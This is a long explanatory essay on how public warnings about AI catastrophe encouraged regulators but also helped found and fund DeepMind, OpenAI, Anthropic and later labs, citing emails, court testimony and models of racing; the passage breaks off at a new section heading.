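# Warnings of AI catastrophe and their opposite effects on regulators and AI labs

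## What makes the effect of a risk warning depend on who reads it?

Since about 2000, a growing number of researchers and writers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work that people can do, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. These warnings are forecasts, made publicly or privately, and they usually come with a call for action. Some readers responded by pressing for laws and safety tests, while others founded, funded or joined companies that build the technology.

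The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It is one sentence long and calls on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it does the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and a US congressman, Ted Lieu. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed.

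The three lab heads signed the warning and kept building AI. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), published in the New York Times, reported that many of the industry leaders who shared these fears were "furiously racing" to outbuild their competitors. Governments took the same warning as a reason for oversight. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted it and wrote that his government was looking at it carefully. By the end of the year, Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

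Three years later the lab heads were in much the same position. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes Amodei and Altman both arguing in September 2026 for slower development, with Amodei's proposed limits depending on coordination across the industry. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out in an Associated Press report that month that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). But in November, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety led a second statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first." *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The law professor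 Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, signed both statements.

A cynic has an easy explanation, which is that the lab heads made up the danger to advertise their products. The dates rule out the "made up" part. Katja Grace, a researcher who has known the worried community from the inside since 2009, set them out on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. When she first stayed with these people there were about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs. DeepMind started the next year, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. (Her chronology leaves open whether the companies now find the idea useful, as one of her commenters replied.)

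Two early warners matter most for what followed. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He initially wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within a few years he had concluded that it would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals, and he has argued this ever since. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience, including technology executives.

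### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) used an invented bank to explain how a belief about the future can come true because people act on it. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

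Robert K. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that sets off new behaviour, which then makes the false belief come true. In a footnote he named its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that the prediction fails. He did not explore that type, but most people who warn about AI hope their warnings will work that way.

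Merton's definition needs one change before it fits AI. He required the belief to be false at the start, and he could simply stipulate that his bank was solvent. Nobody can stipulate how dangerous superintelligence would have been if everyone had kept quiet about it. So it is better to speak of chances. A reflexive forecast is one that changes the chance of the event it forecasts because people act on it; it is self-fulfilling if belief in it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if belief makes the event less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, uses the same looser sense. (A forecast of this kind can still be accurate: the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts.)

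Another of Merton's examples is closer to AI than the bank is. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their weapons stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce one, even if neither side wants it.

The rumour pushes the bank's depositors in one direction because they all want the same thing and can do only one thing about it. Readers of an election forecast, however, belong to opposing camps. According to *Price as Focal Point*, a forecast of a clear win can defeat itself if the favourite's supporters stay at home or the other side's supporters turn out in greater numbers. The paper's account is conditional and leaves open how large any such effect would be. But the same reasoning applies to AI warnings, whose readers differ at least as much as voters do.

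### Four messages in one warning

Someone who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone makes at least four claims: that such a machine is possible, that it would be powerful, that it would be dangerous, and that something should be done. A reader can take in only the first two. Those are enough for a founder or an investor to act on, because together they describe the most valuable product anyone could make. A regulator has little to act on without the claims that the machine would be dangerous and that something should be done.

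AI warnings fit badly into the usual division of forecasts into optimistic and pessimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes optimistic forecasts as attracting funding and talent and signalling urgency to regulators, and pessimistic ones as tending to reduce investment or breed complacency. A warning of catastrophe is optimistic about what AI will be able to do but pessimistic about the consequences, so it can attract funding and prompt regulation at the same time.

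In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes how a warning about AI can lead people to race to build it. People won't worry about AI's danger unless they first believe in its power, so someone trying to warn them starts with the power. But the power is also easier to understand than the danger, and the listener may respond by trying to make sure that people he likes build AI first. Karnofsky calls this choosing the "competition frame" (will the right people build it?) over the "caution frame" (will we all lose?). He wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so outsiders can't check this. He also rejected the stronger conclusion that raising awareness had done more harm than good overall.

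Karnofsky wanted people to explain in detail that an AI that escapes control is dangerous to everybody, including the people who built it, which gives them a reason to go slowly and work together. He thought a vague warning that "AI is dangerous" mostly tells the listener that AI is important. Listeners can also take it to mean that AI is dangerous like a weapon, to whoever lacks it, and the natural response is to get one. He was especially worried about national security officials, whom he expected to treat the warning as a reason to build it first. The pattern of regulators restraining AI while labs race to build it is therefore rough at best, and governments sometimes break it.

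The fourth message is nearly absent from the 2023 statement, whose signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority but proposed no particular measure. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the organisers deliberately avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would have divided people who agreed about the risk. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter in favour of a six-month pause on training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, few of them from the leading labs. The two texts differed in other ways, but the difference in who signed is what one would expect if lab heads accepted the danger and disagreed about the remedy. A lab head could sign the shorter text and regard his own company's safety research as compliance.

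In *Information Hazards*, published three years before his own best-known warning, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. One is the attention hazard, in which "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea raises the risk, even when the idea is already in the open literature. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing damage for the effective ones, and defenders who talk constantly about viral attacks show him where to look. Bostrom allowed that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he added that "one likes to believe" they help on balance. He didn't think silence was safe either, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often draw attention to it.

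The term fits AI only loosely. Bostrom's adversary is looking for a weapon, whereas the founder of a lab is more likely to be looking for profit, scientific discovery or a safe outcome. But the search works the same way. The statistician I. J. Good had published the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, so the people who later warned about it revealed no secret. They singled it out, from all the things an ambitious programmer or a rich investor might pursue, as the one that would matter most.

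### What decides a reader's reaction

Readers who accept all four messages can still do opposite things, partly because they want different things. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch their systems. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing." *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode and builds a mathematical model with two kinds of reader. In the model, a lab publishes verified evidence of a hazard, and defenders respond by protecting themselves. A rival lab learns that rushing is riskier than it had thought, which is a reason to keep its planned pace. It also infers that the sender is probably further ahead than it had thought, which is a reason to speed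 up while it can still contest the lead. If the second reason outweighs the first, the rival sometimes speeds up, even though it fully believes the warning. The result is theoretical, and Ding grants that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

Readers also differ in what they can do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguishes voluntary steps by companies from government actions that "bind everyone", which he warns can also destroy economic value or backfire. An alarmed regulator can restrain every lab in its jurisdiction, whereas the head of a lab controls only their own.

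How much a lab achieves by holding back depends on what the other labs do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the hazard their speed adds. With his illustrative numbers, the takeoff period lasts 18 months if three labs race and 69 months if all of them follow a common rule. If a single lab holds back, the race goes on at the same pace, since the reward for going faster is as large as before. A lab head who expects the rest to carry on is therefore in something like the position of Merton's depositors, for whom leaving money in the bank makes sense only if everybody else does the same.

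The effect of a warning also depends on whether the reader trusts the speaker. President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reported, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, distrusted the same warnings because she thought talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. She wants more attention to safety than the labs' warnings invite, while Sacks wants less. Distrust probably doesn't weaken the four messages equally. A reader who takes a warning as a sales pitch will discount the danger but may still believe that the product is powerful.

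### Mitigation and racing

Mitigation is any action meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely or less harmful, such as testing, regulation or delay. Racing is developing AI faster, or with less caution, to be ahead of a rival. A lab that trains a larger model with no rival in mind is not racing. OpenAI's pause in training counts as mitigation if the company meant it to reduce risk, regardless of its effect on the company's reputation.

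One act can be both mitigation and racing, because mitigation is defined by its purpose and racing by conduct towards a rival. The standard example is founding a lab to do safety research. The founders reason that the danger will come from the most capable models, so safety researchers need to study such models, and somebody sympathetic must train them. Training is expensive, and the investors and customers who fund it want a product close to the best. Each step is taken for the sake of safety, but the result is one more competitor at the frontier. Karnofsky feared that people would overrate the competition frame, and he listed speeding up labs run by wise people as one of its typical actions. In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the number of labs does not affect the industry's total hazard at a given research share common to all labs.

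Founding such a lab may still be justified, because it could lower the risk of catastrophe by more than its entry raises it if it finds safety methods that its rivals adopt or shows regulators what to require. But the founders' intentions don't determine whether it will. They can sincerely want to reduce the risk and still increase it, just as a company that lobbies for regulation out of self-interest can reduce it.

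## Did warnings about superintelligence help found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." By then Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years arguing that AGI would probably kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many of the people now building AGI in the subject, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly any investor would discuss it, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

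Altman probably enjoyed writing this, since Yudkowsky was among the harshest critics of his company. But the claims are specific, and they can be checked against a thesis, a lecture, many emails and later sworn testimony from the people involved. What founders wrote before starting a lab is better evidence of their motives than what they said ten years later, when they had shares to sell or a lawsuit to win and therefore good reason to remember acting for humanity.

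### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, has credited a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 with inspiring him. He said so long afterwards, but he had little to gain by it, since founders usually prefer to take credit for their ideas. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also writes that Yudkowsky inspired a DeepMind co-founder.

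Hagey describes Yudkowsky as at first a proponent of accelerating "the singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. His talk in 2000 therefore promoted AI, or at least came much closer to promoting it than to warning about it. The talk isn't evidence that warnings about AI led to DeepMind, because Legg would have heard the same talk if Yudkowsky had never changed his mind.

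Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence before he helped found DeepMind. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence and then considered the consequences of building a superintelligent machine. Such a machine would come close to having absolute power, he wrote, and careful preparation might avert a disaster and even bring great prosperity. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, attended a lecture Legg gave on the danger in 2009, and the following year the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. In a written interview in 2011 on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky had started, Legg called AI his number one risk of the century. DeepMind was then tiny and little known, so he was unlikely to be saying this to attract customers.

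In 2023 Legg told TIME that he used to bring up how soon AGI might arrive, and the risks it could pose, to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he thought it important that people could think comfortably about things beyond the state of the art. Raising the risks also helped identify people who took AGI itself seriously, a rare and useful quality in 2010.

The founders still needed money. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor. By 2010 Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence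 for years, so this time the help did come from someone who was giving such warnings.

This doesn't show that the alarm moved Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind, found that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest more, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hagey gives Yudkowsky more credit, as a profound influence on Thiel's early AI investments. But Thiel liked unfashionable bets, so the claim that superintelligence was possible could easily have influenced him without the claim that it was dangerous.

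It is just as hard to say what Legg's lecture did to Hassabis. He heard a warning and went into business with the man who gave it. Mallaby describes Hassabis as seeing himself first of all as a pure scientist, who hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein and who never belonged to the crowd that gathered around the singularity. He did share that crowd's belief that a single project gave the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined a small band of elite scientists working in seclusion, something like the Manhattan Project. If Mallaby is right, the warnings affected how Hassabis wanted to build AGI more than whether he wanted to. (Hassabis talked to Mallaby at length and has an obvious interest in the portrait, though "scientist" is less flattering in this context than "guardian of humanity" would have been.)

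The founders' fears showed in the terms on which they sold DeepMind. When Google and Facebook were competing to buy it, Metz and colleagues report, Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Founders interested only in money or science don't usually ask a buyer for an ethics board. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million. Mallaby adds two other reasons for the choice: Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and Hassabis had decided that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

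Suleyman has never accepted that it was odd to fear AI and build it. "I don't see this as a contradictory position," he told the New York Times reporters, because the goal was to reduce the downsides and keep the benefits. He said this in 2023, but the sale conditions from a decade earlier give it some support.

### OpenAI

About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk in the cafeteria of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Metz and colleagues recount that Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. The story must have come from one of the two men, directly or through friends, and it suits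 both, since it shows Hassabis as wise and Musk as quick to act on a danger to humanity.

Musk's reaction is a clear example of a warning leading to investment in the thing it warns of. According to Mallaby, Musk bragged to Google co-founder Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind, which possibly helped prompt Google to buy the company. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and failed. From then on, his fear of AI is hard to separate from his resentment at losing the company.

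Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, recommended the book on his blog in February 2015, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In a second part he asked governments to regulate its development. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, at the time. OpenAI did not yet exist, so none of these people could have been promoting it. The posts are the best evidence that the warnings reached Altman and that he believed them.

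Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost definitely no. If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* cites this as a sign that Altman, like Musk, worried about Google developing AGI. Altman now proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world, and promised that the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

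The emails that followed contain both mitigation and racing, often in the same paragraph. On 24 June Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and said that safety should be a first-class requirement. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. By June he and Musk had also been working on a public letter about regulation, but Altman advised holding it back until the lab was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then. The delay looks more like tactics than a change of heart, but it put the lab ahead of the call for restraint.

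Musk has always told the story of OpenAI's founding differently, saying it began with a quarrel with Page. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests, place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI that December.

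The dates rule out the quarrel as the lab's origin. Altman had proposed the lab in May. On 24 June he set out its mission and governance and asked Musk to take part, and Musk replied "Agree on all." Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, puts the quarrel in 2013, which would make it far too early to be the trigger. It may well have made Musk more willing to pay, which was important. In November 2015 he told the others that they should announce $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

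OpenAI's early emails are mostly about rivals and contain little about extinction, the fear that supposedly led to the lab's founding. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Three days earlier he had asked his colleagues to give OpenAI a high sense of urgency and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. When a journalist asked about his fears that April, he told an aide that caution was wise and that no single company or person should control AI's power, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI."

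The same concern appears in the drafts of the founding announcement. Musk and Altman each wrote an opening about benefiting humanity and keeping AI out of the hands of a few, and neither mentioned catastrophe. The published text did include a warning that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. Karnofsky's distinction between a caution frame and a competition frame fits these men well. They had read a book mainly about a machine that nobody controls, but they seem to have taken from it the question of who would control such a machine.

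In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, an outsider whose name is redacted in court papers wrote to Musk that giving away AI research would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever replied that the outsider was assuming a sudden leap to superintelligence, and that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment. The founders did not change their approach right away.

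In a July 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever listed what it would take "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, a computing cluster more than eight times as large, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. He was already treating leadership of the field as a requirement for building AGI safely. OpenAI (2024) published the email to show why its founders had concluded that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money.

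These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, and each side picked the ones that made the other look bad. But they are still much better evidence than anything either man has said since, because the writers did not know in 2015 that they would end up in court.

### What Musk and Altman swore to in 2026

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk and Altman both testified under oath about why they had founded the lab, and both had a strong interest in the outcome. Musk had a rival AI company, xAI, and was asking the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business and remove Altman, who was defending his job.

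Musk told the jury on 28 April that AI "could kill us all" and that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a specieist (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). This account is much starker than what the New York Times heard about the party. Musk added that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*).

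Musk testified that he had tried to warn President Obama about AI in 2015. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports him as saying that he focused more intently on the danger after meetings with Obama and Google failed to address it. By his account, he turned to a lab after a government and a company ignored him. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, didn't dispute that AGI was dangerous, but he asked whether anyone other than Musk had ever said that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt was trying to show that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge.

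OpenAI argued instead that Musk wanted control and wanted to beat Google. Altman testified on 12 May that in 2017 Musk had insisted on complete control of a proposed for-profit arm, promising that this would be only for the early days but refusing to sign a contract saying so. When his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman called the moment "hair-raising" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). He also said the founders felt no single person should control AGI, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

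The documents from 2017 mostly support Altman on control. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the email in which Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the planned structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They reminded him that he had feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and said they feared it too. Musk had written a week earlier that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he added that this would change quickly and that he would settle for a quarter of the influence on a larger board. Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman too, and in the same email they asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

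The evidence is weaker for the other half of the rival account, that Musk cared more about beating Google than about safety. Altman testified that Musk left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would ever be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Musk did write in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google." *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with having called the company's safety team "jackasses," but he could have despised that team and still feared AI.

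Someone can want control of AGI and also sincerely fear it. A person who believes that AGI would be catastrophic in the wrong hands has to decide who should control it, and Musk may have chosen himself. Altman's explanation of why OpenAI needed a for-profit arm is similarly convenient. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he argues that it was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

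OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that they thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors never ruled on the merits, as Fortune (2026) noted, so the verdict is not a finding about why OpenAI exists.

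The most useful evidence on whether Musk was necessary to OpenAI's founding is a text message Altman sent him in February 2023, before the lawsuit. Altman thanked Musk for his help and added, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you." Altman was trying to soothe an angry former friend, so he was probably flattering Musk somewhat, but he was also conceding a point that he would later have had reason to withhold. Musk replied that he hadn't meant to be hurtful, "but the fate of civilization is at stake." Fortune (2026) found both messages in the pretrial documents.

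### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and "we aren't confident it will go well." It justified training frontier models by saying that safety research required them. Anthropic began selling its chatbot, Claude, that same month, and it had a clear commercial interest in attributing its founding to safety concerns.

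Metz and colleagues give a more political account in The New York Times. They report that Amodei was unhappy about OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 because he thought it was making the lab too commercial. Five people familiar with the matter told them that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left when they failed. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge their interests. They also spoke in 2023, and the article came out a few weeks after a different group of board members had tried to remove Altman, which may have affected how people remembered the earlier attempt.

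Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he had not left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation as such, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. He said the disagreement was about how to commercialise the technology, and that there was no point in arguing forever with somebody else's vision. He had a reason to say so, because Anthropic had by then taken billions from Amazon and Google, and he would have looked inconsistent if he had left over Microsoft's billion.

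Amodei has spoken more openly about trust. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives, and that someone working for a dishonest leader is only contributing to something bad. He seemed to be referring to OpenAI's leadership.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who thinks his product might one day kill everybody will care a great deal about who runs the company and what its investors expect. But a quarrel over direction and honesty could have happened without that fear. Talented people often leave companies to start their own, usually because they disagree with the boss. Crediting the fear requires evidence that it came before the quarrel and changed what the group did next.

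There is decent evidence for the first. While at Google, Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. The paper is about accidents that badly designed systems might cause, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. It cites Bostrom but argues that people can work on such problems without invoking extreme scenarios. So Amodei was publicly committed to safety four years before he left OpenAI, though the paper is weak evidence that forecasts of catastrophe had persuaded him.

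Funding is better evidence of the warnings' influence than mission statements are. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He then helped to found two organisations that study or campaign about catastrophic risks, and he also invested in DeepMind. An investor interested only in returns might also have backed Anthropic, but its first large investment came from someone whose views the warnings had demonstrably changed.

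The people giving these accounts belonged to a small circle with overlapping interests. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was in charge of grants, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 out of concern about AI risk, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He married Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its president. When he wrote of the cases he shouldn't name, he had friends and family in the field and had served on OpenAI's board.

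### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Mallaby found that it rushed the release in response to a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. The rumour was false. Anthropic had such a chatbot but, by its own account, had chosen to use it for safety research first. Before ChatGPT, the leading labs had been fairly cautious about releasing new models to the public. Mallaby writes that after its success "the incentives for gradualism crumbled," and Hassabis told him five months later that "this is wartime."

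If Mallaby is right, a lab founded on fear of AI sped up the AI race with a model it hadn't released. In his account, a rival didn't know the lab was holding the model back and assumed a release was coming. A founder who intends only to reduce risk will find this kind of effect hard to foresee, because it depends on what other people wrongly believe.

How much the rumour mattered is less certain. OpenAI already had the underlying model, and someone would have launched a good chatbot before long, perhaps within months. Fear that rivals were about to launch is also a convenient explanation for a company to give afterwards for a hasty decision. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent the detail that the rumour was wrong, because that detail makes the company look foolish.

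### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Two later labs repeated the pattern with some variations. OpenAI dates Musk's founding of xAI to March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause and a month after he told Altman that the fate of civilisation was at stake. He announced the company in July, said its aim was to understand the universe, and argued that an AI curious enough to want that would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Axios reports that in court in 2026 he said the people building AGI should be free of any need to create financial returns, then had to acknowledge that xAI is a for-profit company. His fear of AI has been on public record since 2014, but by 2023 he had also lost a company and a friend and had a very valuable market to enter, and any one of these could have been reason enough to start xAI.

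Sutskever's case is clearer. He voted to remove Altman in November 2023, left OpenAI the following May, and in June 2024 announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal and only planned product was safe superintelligence. He and his co-founders promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, so distrust of Altman played the same part here as it did at Anthropic. The new company had no product to sell and said it would not release one until it had built superintelligence, so its stated motive was less useful commercially than it was at the other labs.

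### Grading the links

In the table, a link is well documented if participants recorded it at the time, or if reliable witnesses agree on it and nobody disputes it. It is plausible if it rests mainly on later recollection, or if the fear is on record but other motives would also explain the act. It is weak if the dates don't fit or another explanation fits the evidence better. The grades cover what happened, not whether the labs would have been founded anyway.

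| Link | Main evidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's talk in 2000 turned Legg towards superintelligence | Legg's later recollection; Yudkowsky was then promoting superintelligence | Plausible as influence, weak as an effect of warnings |
| Legg's warnings helped to found DeepMind | Thesis of 2008, lecture of 2009, interview of 2011; Hassabis had scientific motives of his own | Plausible |
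| Yudkowsky's introduction led to Thiel's $2.25 million | New York Times interviews, Hagey, Altman's remark of 2023 | Well documented |
| Fear of AI moved Thiel to invest | None from the time; Mallaby points to his taste for contrarian bets | Weak |
| The Mars remark led Musk to invest in DeepMind | Later retelling that flatters both men | Plausible |
| Bostrom's book reached Musk and Altman before OpenAI | Their public posts of 2014 and 2015 | Well documented |
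| The belief that AI was dangerous and unstoppable led Altman to propose a lab | Blog posts and emails of February to June 2015 | Well documented |
| The quarrel with Page caused OpenAI | Musk's sworn testimony; the emails show that the plan was older | Weak as the origin, plausible as a reason for Musk's money |
| Concern about safety led to Anthropic | Amodei's work from 2016; the founders also distrusted Altman | Plausible |
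| People alarmed by the warnings paid for Anthropic's start | Tallinn's lead in the 2021 funding round | Well documented |
| Anthropic's existence hurried ChatGPT | Mallaby's account of the false rumour | Plausible |
| Fear of AI led to xAI | Musk's statements since 2014, against strong commercial and personal motives | Weak |
| Fear of AI led to Safe Superintelligence | The founders' announcement of 2024 and Sutskever's break with Altman | Plausible |

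Altman's claim about Yudkowsky is best supported on DeepMind's funding. It is harder to confirm that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". His ideas reached Altman partly through Bostrom, and Muehlhauser read Altman's drafts, but in the 2015 emails Altman moves from worrying about AI to building it because of Google.

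## Why might a lab race harder when it believes the danger is greater?

In his May 2015 email, Altman reasoned that somebody would build AGI whatever he did, so it had better be someone other than Google. If somebody will build it anyway, a lab that stays out protects nobody, and a more frightening forecast gives it no further reason to stay out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this kind of reasoning mathematically. David Tan, who works in applied finance at Macquarie University in Sydney, wrote mainly about the United States and China, but the arithmetic is the same for two labs.

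### How a shared loss drops out

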